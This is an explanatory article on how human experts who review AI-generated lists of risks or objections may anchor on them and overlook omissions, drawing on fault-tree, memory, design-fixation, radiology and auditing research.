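# Anchoring of human expert reviewers on AI-generated lists of considerations

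## What a reviewer of an AI-written list has to do

Within minutes, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can list the risks of a planned product, the objections to a scientific paper or the open research directions in a field. An organisation that wants to rely on such a list will often ask a human expert to check it. Anchoring here means that the list influences the expert's own search. After reading it, the expert may look less widely for items missing from the list, and the finished review may then have the same gaps.

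Peer review already uses such lists on a large scale. The AI conference AAAI-26 ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 main-track submissions, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In risk assessment, *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a tool that drafts a list of risks for organisers to give participants before a human workshop starts.

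### Judging the items and searching for the rest

A consideration is a distinct, valid risk, objection or research direction that a complete review should contain. The AI list contains the considerations a model has written before or during the review and, in practice, some false items. An omission is a consideration missing from the AI list.

The expert who receives the list has to judge whether each risk on it is real, whether it matters and whether the evidence supports it. The expert also has to search for omissions. A request to "check this list" covers both tasks, but it's easy to judge the items and sign off without looking for what's missing.

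Judging the items on a list takes a lot of work. Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by human reviewers and some by AI, and the ratings took 469 hours. On average, the scientists found 82% to 86% of an AI reviewer's criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The reviewer of an AI-written list therefore has to catch roughly one wrong item in six. An organiser can check the judging by having a second expert rate the same items. Two scientists separately rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness 86% of the time, though chance accounts for a good part of that agreement because most items were correct.

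The search for missing items leaves no comparable record. If the expert returns the list with no additions, an observer can't tell whether the list was complete, the expert searched badly, or the expert didn't search at all.

### Why nobody can certify that nothing is missing

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that a reviewer can't confirm that a list is complete even with a perfect oracle, which correctly judges whether any point the reviewer names is valid. The reviewer has no answer key and can't ask about every conceivable point. One question exposes a false item, because it is already written down. But the same listed items can be valid in two situations where different points are missing, or where perhaps nothing is missing in one of them. The oracle gives identical answers in both situations until the reviewer happens to name a point on which they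 differ, so until then the reviewer can't tell a complete list from an incomplete one.

A reviewer, human or machine, can notice an omission but cannot certify that none remain. A trustworthy count of the valid considerations would show that the list was short, though not what to add. Real reviews have no such count, although there are statistical estimates of the number still missing, which rest on their own assumptions. Other experts' reviews don't provide a complete list either. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing any human reviewer had written, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

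Chen and colleagues also compared how well language models do the two jobs. They took correct lists of words that share a meaning, added two wrong words to some and deleted two right ones from others, and asked the models to repair them. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, caught 86% of the added words and restored 15% of the deleted ones. The larger Qwen2.5-72B restored 38%, but largely because it added words freely. On lists that needed no additions, it proposed about 5.5 per list, compared with 1.2 for the smaller model.

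In a second test, the team made the search much easier by showing GPT-5.1 all fifteen candidate words and a mechanical rule for which of them belonged. The model restored 64% of the deleted words, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the intact lists, and the difference of about nine points was too small to distinguish from zero. For planted wrong words, the same subtraction left 30 points. These tests had models repair word lists, so we would need separate evidence on whether human experts overlook gaps in a list of risks. However, the argument about the oracle applies to people as much as to machines.

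A reviewer who only strikes out bad items makes the list more accurate but does not fill in what it omits. An expert who signs off on such a review vouches only for the items that remain, not for the list's completeness.

The same experiments suggest why AI lists have gaps. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy with completeness, when it judged fifteen words one at a time against a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", but only 0.48 when it had to list the words that fit the rule. So if an AI list omits a point, that is weak evidence that the model would reject the point if someone raised it. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored about 0.98 on both tasks, so language models don't always have this gap. But reasoning works there because the model can check each word against the rule, and there is no similar rule for generating a project's risks.

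### Gaps that several models share

Having a second model do the search instead helps less than an organiser might expect, because models tend to leave out the same things. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same paper by AI reviewers built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro (all three have since had successors). Of the pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers, 21% made the same point, against 3% of the pairs from different human reviewers. The study limited AI reviews to five items but did not limit human reviews, which probably widens that gap. The coverage figures are easier to interpret. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, and three together raised 46%. If the three had missed points independently, they would have raised about 61% (1 − 0.73³), though part of the shortfall is due to some points being hard for anyone to find. Nearly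 all models share a few gaps. In *WHBench* (2026), a test of advice on women's health, 22 models had pass rates between 0.7% and 19.1% on whether they mentioned social determinants of health, such as income and access to insurance. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with each other more often when both are wrong.

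The human search for omissions matters most when the model that wrote the list and the model that checks it both miss the same point. The second model may then report no omissions even though the list is incomplete, and the point enters the review only if a person thinks of it. If the second model would also have found the omission, the organiser has paid an expert for something a model could have done cheaply.

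Running the same model again has a similar weakness. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people and each of 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. They sorted every idea by field of fitness, psychological need and type of product. The people's ideas covered 208 different combinations, compared with 89 for the model's. Prompting can fix some of this. When each session played a different ordinary person, picked at random, GPT-4o's ideas also covered 208 combinations. The study tested product ideas rather than risks, and more varied ideas are not necessarily more valid, but the result is a reason to vary the prompts before concluding that a model has nothing new to add.

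### Anchoring, fixation and automation bias

The word anchoring comes from experiments with numbers. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asking for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65.

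In the looser sense, which applies to lists, anchoring is the influence of something seen first on a later judgement, in this case the influence of a list on the search that follows. Zhou and colleagues use the word this way when they write that participants in risk workshops anchor on familiar risks such as privacy. This differs from the effect of the wheel, whose number carried no information, so any movement towards it was a mistake. An AI list is mostly right, and it is often sensible to use it as a guide to where the important points are. The wheel also shifted a single estimate, whereas a list would have to change which points come to mind or how soon the expert stops looking. The size of the classic effect is therefore very weak evidence about the size of this one.

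A closely related effect is fixation, which means staying close to examples already seen when trying to produce new ideas. A person's own early ideas can cause it, even without an outside list. Deng and colleagues found it in people and in GPT-4o to nearly the same degree. Over ten ideas, each further idea added about one new category on average, out of a possible three.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error, one for each of the reviewer's jobs. The reviewer may accept a false item because the machine listed it, which automation researchers call a commission error, or overlook a missing item because the machine didn't list it, which they call an omission error. An omission error is a failure by the reviewer, while an omission as defined above is a gap in the AI list, whether or not anyone notices it.

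Anchoring and automation bias can lead reviewers to add the same few items to an AI-written list. An anchored reviewer has searched, perhaps for hours, but mostly for items similar to those listed. A reviewer with automation bias assumed the list was complete and hardly searched. An organiser would want to know which bias a reviewer had, because an instruction to look harder might well help with automation bias but do little against anchoring.

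### What the search is worth

Coverage is the share of all valid considerations that the finished review contains. Recall on omissions, written r, is the share of the omissions that the human reviewer finds. Let m be the share of valid considerations on the AI list. The omissions are then a share 1 − m of the total, the reviewer finds a fraction r of them, and if the reviewer also keeps every valid item listed,

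coverage = m + (1 − m) × r.

The condition matters. A reviewer who wrongly strikes out two valid items has cancelled the gain from finding two omissions.

The value of r may depend on the order of work, and there are three arrangements to compare. In a list-first review, the expert reads the AI list before searching. In an independent-first review, the expert searches and records the findings before seeing the AI list. In a parallel review, the expert and the model each produce a list without seeing the other's, and then someone merges the two.

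In a hypothetical case with 40 valid considerations, the AI list includes 28 of them, so m is 70% and the list omits 12.

| | Searches first | Reads the list first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid considerations on the AI list | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Omissions the reviewer finds | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Recall on omissions (r) | 50% | 17% |
| Considerations in the finished review | 34 | 30 |
| Coverage | 85% | 75% |

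Recall on omissions falls by about 33 percentage points but coverage by only ten, because the search can affect only the 30% of considerations that the model left out. Searching before reading the AI list also takes time, and much of what the expert finds will already be on the list and add nothing to coverage.

The same fall in r lowers coverage more when the list is weaker. Zhou and colleagues compared the output of all their AI systems with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had thought of in workshops, and the output matched 108 of the risks (44%). This share only approximates m, because the practitioners did not think of every valid risk. If m were 44%, the drop in r from a half to a sixth would lower coverage by nearly 19 percentage points.

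These estimates also depend on the field and the length of the AI list. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that reviews by a GPT model reproduced 52% of the human reviewers' pooled concerns at the machine-learning conference ICLR and 33% at *Nature Communications*, compared with 27% and 14% for a single human reviewer. The GPT reviews contained a median of 36 concerns each, against 11 in the human ones, and most of the advantage disappeared after adjusting for length. A longer list can therefore raise m, but it also gives the reviewer more items to judge and, quite possibly, less time for the search.

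In the example, the fall from six omissions found to two is an assumption. A list might even raise r, because an expert who doesn't have to come up with the obvious points has more time to look for others. Experiments are needed to find out whether r falls when the list comes first, and by how much.

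## Whether experts notice what a list leaves out

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system can fail. The failure goes at the top, and the branches below it group the possible causes under headings. The tree is effectively a list of risks, and a whole heading can be missing without leaving a visible gap. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether readers notice such omissions by removing branches from a tree and asking people how many failures the remaining branches did not explain.

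### The car that won't start

The tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Each branch listed specific causes, such as loose or corroded terminals under the battery. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems".

Of the college students who took part, 93 saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone had to think of 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and divide the 100 delays among the branches. All three groups were told in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

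A reader who noticed the missing branches would add their share to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". Readers of the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed 14.0%.

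The researchers repeated the test with professional garage mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and sixteen saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results for both kinds of reader. The expected figure in each row comes from the answers the same kind of reader gave for the full tree.

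| Readers | Branches removed | Expected under "all other" | Given under "all other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students did even worse than the table suggests. Because the answers had to add up to 100, "all other" would have risen even if a reader hadn't thought of the missing branches at all. Someone who kept the remaining branches in the same proportions as the full-tree group would have put 12.8% under "all other" in the first row, and the students put 14.0%. In the second row, the same calculation gives 16.7%, compared with an actual 22.7%. The mechanics put 21.5%, compared with a calculated 9.7%, so they did allow for some of what was missing.

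Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. When the same three branches were deleted, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other" (15.5 of 38.1 percentage points), compared with 16% for the students (6.2 of 39.0). The size of that advantage is very uncertain because the groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. But the mechanics, with 15 years in the trade, still left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for.

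The expected figures are themselves opinions. Nobody compared them with repair records, so the experiment shows that two groups of similar people gave inconsistent answers, but not which group was more accurate. The number of branches also affected the answers. When the researchers presented one set of problems as two branches instead of one, people judged it to account for about 30% more failures. The full tree spread its problems over more branches than the pruned one did, which would have raised the expected figure, but this can't explain the whole gap. "All other" in the first pruned tree had to cover four branches, which is like merging two into one twice. Dividing 46.8% by 1.3 twice gives about 28%, still double what the students answered.

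In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start. A reviewer who reads a short list of risks may therefore think both that the list is nearly complete and that the whole project is safer.

### Why the remainder looks small

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the tendency to judge something as frequent when examples of it come easily to mind. Readers give "all other problems" a small share because they can think of almost no examples of it, whereas a heading such as "ignition system" reminds them of faulty coils and worn spark plugs.

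There are at least two other possible explanations, and *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested all three. One is ambiguity. If the ignition branch is missing, a reader may think of a faulty coil but file it under "other engine problems", which leaves "all other" too small even though the reader remembered the cause. Another is credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree was competent and included everything important. To separate the explanations, the researchers had people generate causes of the fault and sort causes into categories, and varied how credible the story behind the tree was.

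Russo and Kolzow found that availability was the broad problem. Ambiguity in the causes or categories made the problem worse when the tree's designer couldn't remove it. The subjects had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow couldn't trace any of the underestimation to credibility.

Ambiguity is likely to matter a lot with AI lists, which often contain broad items. Suppose an AI list for a hospital project includes "data protection risks", and the reviewer thinks of a former contractor who still has a working login. The reviewer may decide that the list already covers this and leave it out of the review, although nobody who later reads "data protection risks" will think of the contractor.

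The result on credibility is a reason to doubt that it would help to remind reviewers that the list comes from a fallible model. If readers underestimate what a list omits because the missing items don't come to mind, distrusting the author won't supply those items. The original instructions warned that the tree was probably incomplete, and the students' answers were still far off. But every group received that warning, so we can't tell what effect it had. A 1994 cover story about a fault tree is also very different from a reviewer's opinion of a particular AI model. Trust could still affect whether a reviewer searches for missing items, which none of these experiments measured.

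### Knowing the field, and thinking of further causes

The mechanics' small advantage reappears in later work. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) compared people who knew more and less about the subject of a pruned tree. Those who knew more were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust completely for what was missing. Reviewers with deep knowledge of the field should therefore have a better sense of how much a list leaves out, but still underestimate it.

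In 1988, Dubé-Rioux and Russo found the same underestimation among professional managers. Having the managers generate further causes before judging reduced it. This fits the availability explanation well, because a manager who has thought of several unlisted causes no longer sees the "all other" category as empty.

Ofir's second experiment complicates that advice, because people who had to generate more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a lower share than people who had to generate fewer. They found the longer set hard to produce and took that as a sign that there wasn't much left to find. In two further experiments, Ofir found that people who knew little about the subject judged by how easily reasons came to mind, while people who knew more judged by the reasons they had recalled. That may be why the exercise helped the managers, who were thinking about their own profession.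 However, the two studies differ in other ways, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

Few reviewers are experts on everything an AI list covers. A security engineer, for example, may review a list of risks covering both network intrusion and employment law. The engineer will probably judge the network section by the risks that come to mind, so being asked for more should raise their estimate of how many are missing. In employment law, the engineer may struggle to think of a third or fourth risk and conclude that the list covers that area well. Asking for ten more could then increase the engineer's confidence in the list when the organiser wanted to reduce it.

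When experts see the list first, difficulty in thinking of more points is a particularly poor sign that the list is complete, because a model tends to include the points that most people would think of. The remaining points are hard to find whether there are two or twenty, so an expert who struggles for half an hour learns little about how many are left.

### From a low estimate to a short search

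All these experiments asked people to estimate a share. The mechanics estimated how many failures in a hundred belonged under "all other". The experimenters didn't ask them to look for the missing branches, and some might have named the ignition system within a minute if asked. The results therefore don't directly measure recall on omissions. They also weight each cause by how often it happens, whereas coverage counts every consideration once. A mechanic could consistently believe that there are fifty "other" problems and that together they cause 5% of failures.

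A reviewer's estimate of how much is missing matters because a reviewer who thinks little is missing has little reason to look. Suppose an hour of searching finds a quarter of the missing considerations. For the earlier hypothetical list, which omits 12 of 40 valid considerations, the first hour would find three. Suppose also that the reviewer has other work and will search for an hour only if they expect to find at least one new point. They would then search only if they thought at least four considerations were missing.

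The students with the first pruned tree gave "all other" about 30% of what they should have. A reviewer who underestimates omissions that badly would think three or four considerations are missing when 12 are. This reviewer expects just under one point from an hour of searching, so signs off without searching. A reviewer who underestimates by about half, as the mechanics did, thinks six are missing and expects one or two points from the hour. This reviewer starts searching, finds three, and has good reason to think the first estimate was too low.

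The numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that the percentages for causes of car trouble also apply to items on a list. But the example shows why the decision to start searching matters so much. A search can correct a low estimate, so a reviewer who never searches misses that correction and may feel that the quick sign-off was justified.

Experts who underestimate what a list leaves out may stop searching too soon, but this depends on who decides when they stop. If the organiser pays for three hours and the expert works all three, a low estimate can't shorten the search, though it may make it half-hearted. A volunteer peer reviewer with a deadline is much more likely to stop early. Reading the list could also narrow the search by interfering with memory or by making people stop early, even when they know that a lot is missing. Testing for those effects requires experiments in which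 people actually search.

### When a thorough list is a good sign

People have some reason to think that a thorough-looking list leaves little out. They tend to think of obvious points before obscure ones, so if a colleague's list of risks includes an obscure valve defect, the colleague has probably also thought of fire. A long list also used to take a lot of time to write, and a person who spends that time usually cares about getting it right.

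Russo and Kolzow found no sign that readers missed the gaps because they trusted the diagram, as the credibility explanation holds. Such trust would have been reasonable, since people don't ordinarily leave the battery out of a careful diagram of why cars don't start. A reader who assumed the diagram was honest work would have expected only small gaps, but the experimenters left branches out deliberately, and in the second pruned tree they removed branches that the full-tree group held responsible for 53% of failures. The students also drove or rode in cars, so they could have thought of a flat battery without relying on the diagram.

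Careful experts leave important branches out of real analyses, as examples collected by Slovic and colleagues show. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables controlling several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Early DC-10 airliners failed in flight because the designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. In both cases, one event disabled parts that the analysts had treated as separate. A list organised part by part has no obvious heading for such an event, so adding detail under each heading would not have exposed the gap.

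Independent assessors of such work are in much the same position as the reviewer of an AI list. In a discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor applied the 1978 result to safety cases, the documents in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough to use. The contributor cited a 2006 review by Greenwell and colleagues that found omitted evidence in all three safety cases it examined. The review shows that finished, professional documents can have gaps, but not how often assessors overlook them.

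The usual reasons for trusting a list that looks thorough are even weaker when an AI wrote it. A model can make a list longer with almost no difficulty, so length mostly reflects what the prompt asked for. An obscure item is poor evidence that the obvious ones are present, because a model can write fluently about rare complications and still omit a whole category. Nearly all the models in *WHBench* left out income and access to insurance. A model also can't list a risk that depends on facts it has never received, such as a site's maintenance history or a quarrel between two departments. The reviewer may be the only person involved who knows those facts, and an otherwise excellent list can miss all of them.

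The amount of detail within items also deserves little weight. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to all or some of a fault tree's branches changed people's judgements only slightly. Readers who saw just the name of a branch could estimate quite accurately how troublesome it would look with all its causes filled in. Whether the branch appeared at all mattered more. Splitting a branch also had a larger effect than adding detail, so an AI list that divides privacy into three overlapping items may make privacy look bigger and the unlisted remainder look smaller.

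A model's past performance is a better guide to how much a list omits than the list's appearance. If a model usually includes a share m of the valid considerations, a list with n valid items suggests that about n × (1 − m) / m are missing. For 28 valid items, that is 12 omissions if m is 70%, but about 36 if m is 44%, the estimate from Zhou and colleagues' study, though the two lists could look equally thorough. An organiser can estimate m only from earlier reviews in the same field in which people searched independently. Those searches will also have missed some points, so the true number of omissions is probably higher than the formula gives.

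## Why seeing a list first can narrow a reviewer's own search

If a reviewer underestimates how much a list leaves out, an organiser can tell them that about 12 considerations are probably missing and pay for three hours of searching. The reviewer may still search less well than they would have without seeing the list. Reading the listed items can make related points harder to recall, and examples can make new ideas more like them. Someone who has already found one problem may miss the next, and reading somebody else's explanation can keep people from thinking of their own. Researchers in psychology, design, radiology and auditing have studied these effects, mostly before language models existed and usually with tasks much simpler than a review.

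### Recalling the rest of a set

In 1968, Norman Slamecka had people learn lists of words and then showed some of them part of the list as a reminder while they tried to recall the rest. If one word leads to another in memory, the reminder should have helped. Instead, people who saw it recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who had no reminder. Psychologists call this effect part-list cuing. (In these experiments "recall" just means remembering, which is separate from recall on omissions.)

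In *Self-paced part-list cuing*, Wallner and Bäuml (2021) varied when the reminder appeared. They had 144 students study 24 unrelated nouns and then gave them two minutes to recall 12 from their first letters. Students who saw the other 12 nouns just before the recall test remembered 37%, compared with 49% for students who never saw them. A separate group could display the other nouns at any time by pressing a button. This group waited about 50 seconds on average and recalled 47%, which was not statistically different from the group with no reminder. With new words and another 144 students, recall was 42% with the early reminder, 52% with none and 52% with the button.

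In the first experiment, the early reminder made students recall about one and a half fewer words out of 12, a quarter less than they otherwise would have. Suppose an AI list had the same effect on a reviewer who would find 6 of 12 omissions when working alone. The reviewer would then find four or five, and coverage in the earlier example of 40 considerations would fall from 85% to about 81%. That loss matters, but part-list cuing alone would not reduce the number of omissions found from six to two, as the example assumed.

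The late reminder didn't help students recall more, either, so showing reviewers the AI list after they have searched independently probably won't help them remember many more points.

*The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews three main explanations of part-list cuing. The first is blocking, in which reading the listed items strengthens the memory of them, so they keep coming to mind when the person tries to think of others. The second is inhibition, in which going over the listed items suppresses the memory of the others. The third is strategy disruption, in which people store material in their own order and a list in a different order interrupts their recall. For example, a safety engineer may normally think through a chemical plant from the intake to the outlet, and a list arranged by severity would interrupt that sequence.

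These explanations predict different results when the list is taken away. An interrupted expert can go back to their old way of searching, but suppressed memories should stay weak for a while. Bäuml and Aslan (2006), in *Part-List Cuing Can Be Transient and Lasting*, tested this by giving students two tests, separated by two minutes of rating faces, with the reminder present only in the first. Every student also took both tests on different words without a reminder. The table shows the share of the remaining words they recalled in two of the experiments, the first with 72 students and the second with 48.

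| How students learned the words | First test, with reminder | First test, no reminder | Second test, after a reminder | Second test, no earlier reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: two rounds of study and testing | 80.6% | 90.3% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Experiment 1: one round of study | 56.6% | 69.8% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| Experiment 3: made the words into a story | 61.1% | 70.1% | 67.3% | 69.8% |
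| Experiment 3: read the words aloud once | 48.2% | 59.3% | 47.1% | 57.9% |

The reminder lowered recall in all four groups. Once it was removed, students who had connected the words to one another recovered almost completely, while those who had seen the words only once did not. A further experiment controlled the order of recall and still found a lasting loss, of about nine points with the reminder and eight points after it, so the result can't be explained by students writing down the reminder words first and then tiring. However, "lasting" here means only a few minutes, and Lehmer and Bäuml point to another study that conflicts with this pattern.

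Reviewers probably have both kinds of knowledge. An engineer who has run a plant for ten years knows it as a connected whole, and should get most of that knowledge back by closing the AI list and starting again from the intake. But if the same engineer skimmed the project file once that morning, its details are more like words read aloud once, and closing the list might not bring them back.

A reminder can also help. Lehmer and Bäuml describe experiments in which people who had learned words loosely recalled more with a reminder when tested 48 hours later, apparently because it brought back the setting in which they had learned the words. People who had learned the words as a connected whole did about equally well with and without the reminder. A reviewer who read the project file two days ago might therefore benefit from a list that mentions parts of it. The delay came between learning and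 the reminder, so these experiments don't show that waiting two days after reading an AI list undoes its effect.

The effect may be smaller in real reviews because reviewers work out some considerations by reasoning, rather than simply remembering them. Lehmer and Bäuml report that part-list cuing also occurs with general knowledge, so it isn't confined to freshly learned lists. However, Bäuml and Aslan's category experiments deliberately tested recall of the more common words, because earlier work suggested that recall of these is impaired most. An AI list usually includes the common points and omits the rarer ones.

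How much of the list the reviewer sees may also matter. Roediger (1973), in *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets*, gave people the names of categories they had studied, sometimes with words from those categories. People recalled fewer other words from a category when they saw its name with examples than when they saw the name alone. An organiser who wants to guide an expert's search could therefore try showing only the headings of the AI list.

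Other people's contributions seem to interfere similarly. Groups who recall a list together remember less than the same number of people who work alone and then pool their answers, and Lehmer and Bäuml report that strategy disruption is again the leading explanation. An expert who takes turns with a chatbot to list risks may experience similar disruption, although these experiments involved only people.

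### Staying close to examples

An expert reviewer has to remember relevant points and also come up with ones that nobody has taught them. Design researchers have studied this second kind of search since David Jansson and Steven Smith published their experiments on fixation in 1991. They gave engineering students and professional designers a problem, such as designing a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them an example solution with known flaws. Those who saw the example came up with about as many designs as the others, but more of their designs shared its features. The instructions for the cup ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example had both, and people who saw it were more likely to include them.

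A reviewer fixated on the AI's list could add many items without searching widely, so the number of additions could overstate how broad the search was. Suppose the AI list for a school's tutoring app includes "pupils' records could leak". The reviewer adds that teachers' messages could leak, then that parents' payment details could leak. All these points may be valid, but the reviewer hasn't considered whether pupils will stop asking their teachers for help.

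Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?* and found that people who saw examples had more ideas related to those examples, and that their ideas fell into fewer categories. The ideas were also more novel, which helps a designer who needs one original product. For a reviewer, though, a novel variation on a listed risk doesn't make up for a category of risk that nobody examined.

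Part of this effect may come from how ideas are counted. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* contrasts two explanations of why examples limit variety. Designers may unconsciously conform to the examples, or the examples may already include some of the solutions they would have proposed. Suppose a reviewer working alone would think of 20 considerations, of which 14 are on the AI list and six are not. If the reviewer reads the list first and adds only new points, they would contribute six considerations instead of 20, even though they found just as many of the list's omissions. An experiment that counts all of a person's ideas could make a list look more harmful than it is. But counting wouldn't explain why people copied a straw they were told to avoid, so at least some of the effect is probably conformity.

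*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), an early experiment with generative AI, found similar problems. Sixty people sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. Some worked without support, while others used an image search engine or an AI image generator. People with the image generator had fewer ideas than those without support, and their ideas were less varied, less original and closer to the example. Sketches tended to resemble the example more when the person's AI images did (a moderate correlation). Some people moved away from the example but became fixated on the AI images.

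Some participants had put features of the example into their prompts, so the generator's output repeated them. This could easily happen with AI lists. An organiser who pastes last year's risk register into the prompt may get a list with the same emphasis and then show it to a reviewer as if it were an independent assessment.

The study used image tools that are now more than two years old, and the time people spent writing prompts may account for some of the missing ideas. Its results also don't settle the matter for generative AI in general. *Inkspire* (2025), a paper on a sketching tool for designers, describes the experimental findings on AI and fixation as contradictory. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) propose in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* that some examples can widen a search. In *FlexMind* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 20 people explored ideas more deeply,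 and no less broadly, with a tool that listed trade-offs. However, the comparison group used ChatGPT, so the study can't show how broadly participants would have searched alone.

Telling reviewers to ignore the list probably won't prevent fixation. Deng and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Galinsky and colleagues in which people unknowingly borrowed from examples, even after being told not to. Trying not to think about something can keep it in mind. Deng and colleagues also cite research suggesting that experts are more prone to fixation than novices, because deep knowledge makes their view of a problem more stable. An organiser therefore can't assume that a senior reviewer will avoid it.

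### Missing the next problem

Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for a common kind of miss, in which finding one abnormality in an image makes a radiologist less likely to report another. In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues tested this by showing radiologists chest X-rays with and without an artificial nodule. The radiologists reported fewer of the real abnormalities when the nodule was there.

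Radiologists who miss a second abnormality after finding a first haven't always stopped looking, although the name "satisfaction of search" suggests they have. In eye-tracking studies from the 1990s, radiologists kept searching after the first find and often looked straight at the abnormality they missed. When Berbaum's group repeated the chest experiment in 2015, they mainly found that radiologists had become more reluctant to report anything further. So some of these misses happen when the radiologist decides whether a mark is worth reporting, and a longer search wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

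A reviewer of an AI list starts with 28 items already found. One reviewer may decide that these are enough and stop after ten minutes. Another may search for the full three hours and think of a supplier who might go bankrupt, but leave it out because it seems minor next to the fire and the data breach already listed. Both reviews omit the supplier risk, and an observer who knew only how long each reviewer worked would misjudge the second one. The comparison with radiology is limited because a radiologist has the missed abnormality in front of them, while the reviewer has to think of the missing item.

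Blocking could also make people stop early, according to a model of memory that Dewey Rundus proposed in 1973. In his model, a person who searches memory sometimes comes up with an item they already have, and counts this as a failure. After a certain number of failures, the person gives up. If each attempt has the same chance p of producing something new, and the person gives up after k failures, the expected number of new items is

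k × p / (1 − p).

Suppose a reviewer stops after ten failed attempts to think of a new point. If one attempt in three succeeds, the reviewer finds five new points on average before stopping. If the listed items come to mind so often that only one attempt in six succeeds, the average is two. Halving the success rate cuts the number of new points by more than half because the reviewer also reaches ten failures in fewer attempts.

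Bäuml and Aslan reject Rundus's model as a general explanation of part-list cuing. In their earlier work, people forgot other words on the list when some were given as reminders, but not when they studied those same words again, so strengthening the words wasn't enough to cause forgetting. The model's arithmetic still applies to anyone who gives up after a number of failed attempts, whatever causes the failures.

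Wallner and Bäuml show why running dry is a poor reason to stop. They had 48 students recall 12 of the nouns without a reminder and change pencils every 30 seconds, so that the colours recorded when each word came. The students had recalled 34% after 30 seconds, 43% after 60, 47% after 90 and 49% after two minutes. The researchers fitted a standard curve to these figures,

F(t) = N × (1 − e^(−t/τ)),

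where F(t) is the percentage recalled by time t, N is the percentage the students would reach with unlimited time, and τ sets how quickly they approach it. They estimated N at 48.7% and τ at 25.9 seconds. On this curve, students reach about 85% of their final total by 50 seconds, which was roughly when students with the button asked for the reminder. That is probably why it did so little harm.

After two minutes, the students could add almost nothing more, though half the words were still missing. They had no reminder, so running out of ideas can mislead reviewers whether or not they have seen the AI list.

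### Explanations from a superior or a decision aid

Auditors often have to explain an unexpected change in a company's accounts, such as a sudden rise in its profit margin. The cause might be a genuine improvement, an error in counting stock or fraud. Auditors rarely start without a possible explanation, because a manager may already have suggested one. Bryan Church and Arnold Schneider tested this in 1993 and reported that a superior's suggestion interfered with auditors' efforts to think of other explanations.

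An auditor's own first idea may also narrow their search. Joseph, Heiman-Hoffman and Moser (1995), in *The Impact of an Auditor's Initial Hypothesis on Subsequent Performance*, cite earlier evidence that auditors tend to think of common errors first. They expected this first idea to make it harder to switch to another, which would be a particular problem when the true cause is rare. If that is right, a reviewer who hasn't seen the AI list still has a starting point that limits their search, but it comes from their own experience. Hiding the list could still be useful, because the reviewer's first idea may differ from the model's.

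A study by Anderson and colleagues in 1997 comes closer to an AI list, because the auditors got their hypotheses from a computerised decision aid. Those who focused on a list made up mostly of errors became more inclined to think that an error had caused the change in the accounts. A published response, *Comment on 'The Effects of Interference and Availability from Hypotheses'* (1997), argues that the result is hard to interpret because of the amount of information the auditors received and the requirement to reassess the probability of error. The second objection seems serious, since people may take a request to reassess as a hint to change their answer. The result also concerns how likely the auditors thought an error was and, like the fault-tree results, doesn't show what they would have found by searching.

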